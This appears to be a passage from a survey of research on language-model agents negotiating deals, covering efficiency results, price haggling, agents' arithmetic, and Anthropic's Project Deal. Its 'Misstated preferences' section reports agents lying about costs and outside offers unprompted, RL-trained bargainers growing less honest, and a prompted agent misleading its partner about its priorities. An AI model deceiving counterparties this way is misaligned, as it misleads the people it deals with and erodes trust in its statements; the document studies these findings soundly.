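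Poor guesses about the other side may explain more of it. When asked afterwards, the agents named their partner's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess. The researchers also gave the finished transcripts to a model that had not taken part, along with a point table of its own. From the same transcripts, the model identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time when its table matched the partner's and 51.6% when its table had the opposite priorities. Its guesses partly reflected its own assigned priorities. A single model answered all these questions, so other models may not show the same bias.

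But knowing the other side's preferences may not be enough. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave some agents information about their partner's preferences. The agents represented these preferences accurately early in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better deals. They often gave their partners what they wanted without asking for something valuable to themselves in return, and opening offers influenced the final deals more than the utilities did.

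"Share of the possible total" needs careful interpretation in all such experiments because it depends on scaling each agent's table to add up to 100, which is only a convention, like range normalization. Whether a deal is efficient doesn't depend on the scales, but a yes-or-no test of efficiency treats a deal just short of the frontier the same as a terrible one.

### Job offers and prices

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026) tested 13 language models on exercises from business-school negotiation courses and collected over 25,000 transcripts. Each side had private utilities and a private alternative to a deal, and the two sides could exchange messages for up to six rounds. In one exercise, they negotiated a job offer that covered salary, bonus, start date, location and other terms. Utility in this exercise is partly transferable because salary moves money from one side to the other.

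Each model negotiated the job offer with a copy of itself 20 times. The table shows the average joint gain over no deal as a share of the largest possible gain. In the last column, the agents had extra software that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round.

| Negotiators | Share of possible joint gain | With tracking and planning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
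| Pairs of business students | 87.4% | – |
| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

GPT-5 did significantly better than the 23 student pairs, and the extra software helped several weaker models most. These results look much better than those in *Mind or Message?*, and the gap is probably larger than it seems because the measures differ. Zhu and colleagues count only gains above each side's alternative, while *Mind or Message?* reports a percentage of total points. If the best package is worth 140 points in total and each side could get 30 elsewhere, losing 20.5% of the total means losing 36% of the gain from agreeing. The tasks and models differ too, and Zhu and colleagues had already excluded models that couldn't complete this job-offer exercise. All the models in the table now have successors, which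 may perform better.

When different models negotiated with each other across three exercises, individual models reached deals 78.9% to 96.5% of the time. A high rate isn't always a good sign, because a few models occasionally accepted deals that were worse for them than walking away.

Price haggling is a different task because it often involves a single issue on which the two sides have opposite interests (*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, 2026). If both value money linearly, every deal has the same total value, so haggling shows only whether they agree and how they split it. In Zhu and colleagues' property sale, GPT-5 captured 60.3% of the gains against business students in 68 sessions. In 40 sessions of a second job-offer exercise, it captured 46.2%, not significantly different from half.

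A task can also combine a price with a choice of contract. The agents should then choose the contract with the largest total value and use the price to divide it, as in the cluster example with payments. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested this with buyers and sellers on 160 tasks and found that the agents reached agreements easily, but few of them were good. The most efficient model, a version of Claude, came within 0.05 of the frontier in 21.2% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%.

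Fewer still, 8.5% for Claude and 8.1% for GPT-5.4, were both efficient and reasonably equal. The standard for equality was lenient, requiring only that the product of the two shares be at least 0.20, which on the frontier allows any division between about 28:72 and 72:28. So even when agents can pay each other, they often fail to find an efficient plan.

Agreement rates also do not show how long agents take to agree. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) therefore compares supply-chain negotiations with a theoretical benchmark in which rational agents agree within two rounds whenever trade benefits both. It measures the gains before and after subtracting the cost of the extra rounds.

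### Misstated preferences

Language-model agents misstate their positions without being told to. Zhu and colleagues had another language model judge the transcripts and checked its judgements against people's. The lie rate was 11.3% for Grok-4, 33.9% for GPT-5.2 and 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Agents often lied more when they haggled only over price than when they negotiated several issues. The rate rose from 6.4% to 46.8% for o4-mini-high and from 23.3% to 50.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents haggling over price have little to argue with except claims that nobody can check, such as their costs or offers from others.

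*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) also found that some models invented alternative offers, and o4-mini did so most. Van Damme and Lang's theorem implies that agents should often ignore such claims if they can't verify them. In Zhu and colleagues' data, agents that lied more than their counterparts did only slightly better. When the difference between two agents' lie rates was one standard deviation larger, the agent that lied more got about 1.9 percentage points more of the gains. This is a correlation, and stronger bargainers may just lie more.

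Training agents to maximize their own utility may make bargaining worse. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), buyers and sellers trained this way with reinforcement learning bargained harder and became less honest, although nothing in the reward encouraged deception. Their language stayed bland while their offers moved past the other side's walk-away point. When both sides were trained, they destroyed joint gains, even without the conflicting norms that divided Stastny and colleagues' learning agents.

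An agent can also mislead while saying little that is false. In an example from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), two countries negotiate over a river. Country A values irrigation at 5 and hydropower at 1, while Country B values them at 2 and 4. The researchers told A to deceive B, and A convinced B that A cared most about hydropower. A could then present giving up hydropower as a sacrifice.

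Counting false statements gave this conversation a deception score of only 0.2, while measuring how far B's beliefs moved from the truth gave 0.72. A ended up with more utility than B, but that alone doesn't show that A would have got less by being honest. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a stricter test. It uses an agent's messages to reconstruct the preferences it claimed, and counts a violation only if these differ from its assigned preferences in a way that changed the outcome in its favour.

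### Assigned scores and real preferences

In most of these experiments, the "private utilities" are instructions. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), for example, one prompt lists an option on noise controls as the agent's top priority, worth 44 out of a possible 100 points. The agent has no other stake in noise controls, and it loses nothing if the talks fail.

A poor deal may therefore mean that the agent misread its instructions, made an arithmetic error, or followed a habit of being agreeable that it learned in training. Arithmetic errors alone could explain many poor deals, since an agent that can't work out its score can't reliably maximize it. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1's calculations were correct in 5.4% of cases and Grok-3's in 15.3%, compared with 100% for GPT-5.2.

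Finding out what an agent itself wants would require something like von Neumann and Morgenstern's choices between lotteries, which tasks with point tables don't include. The tables in these multi-issue tasks also usually add up separate points for each issue, so they leave out preferences like those of the computer buyers, for whom the best operating system depends on the processor.

Assigned scores are less of a problem when an agent works for someone else, because the utilities that matter are then the owner's. The difficulty is finding out what the owner wants. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Claude agents then haggled for them without further human input, with a budget of $100 each. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals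 worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market as experiments. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Across the four versions, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku.

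Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale, once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers gave in their interviews. By contrast, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that warmth, dominance and planning all mattered to performance in a competition where people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The competitors refined their prompts over several attempts, whereas Anthropic's employees gave their instructions once, in a short interview.

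Because the goods and preferences in *Project Deal* were real, nobody knows the largest gain the agents could have achieved. The interviews recorded what people said they would pay, which may differ from what the goods were worth to them. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It judged his taste correctly but overestimated how much a second snowboard would be worth to him.
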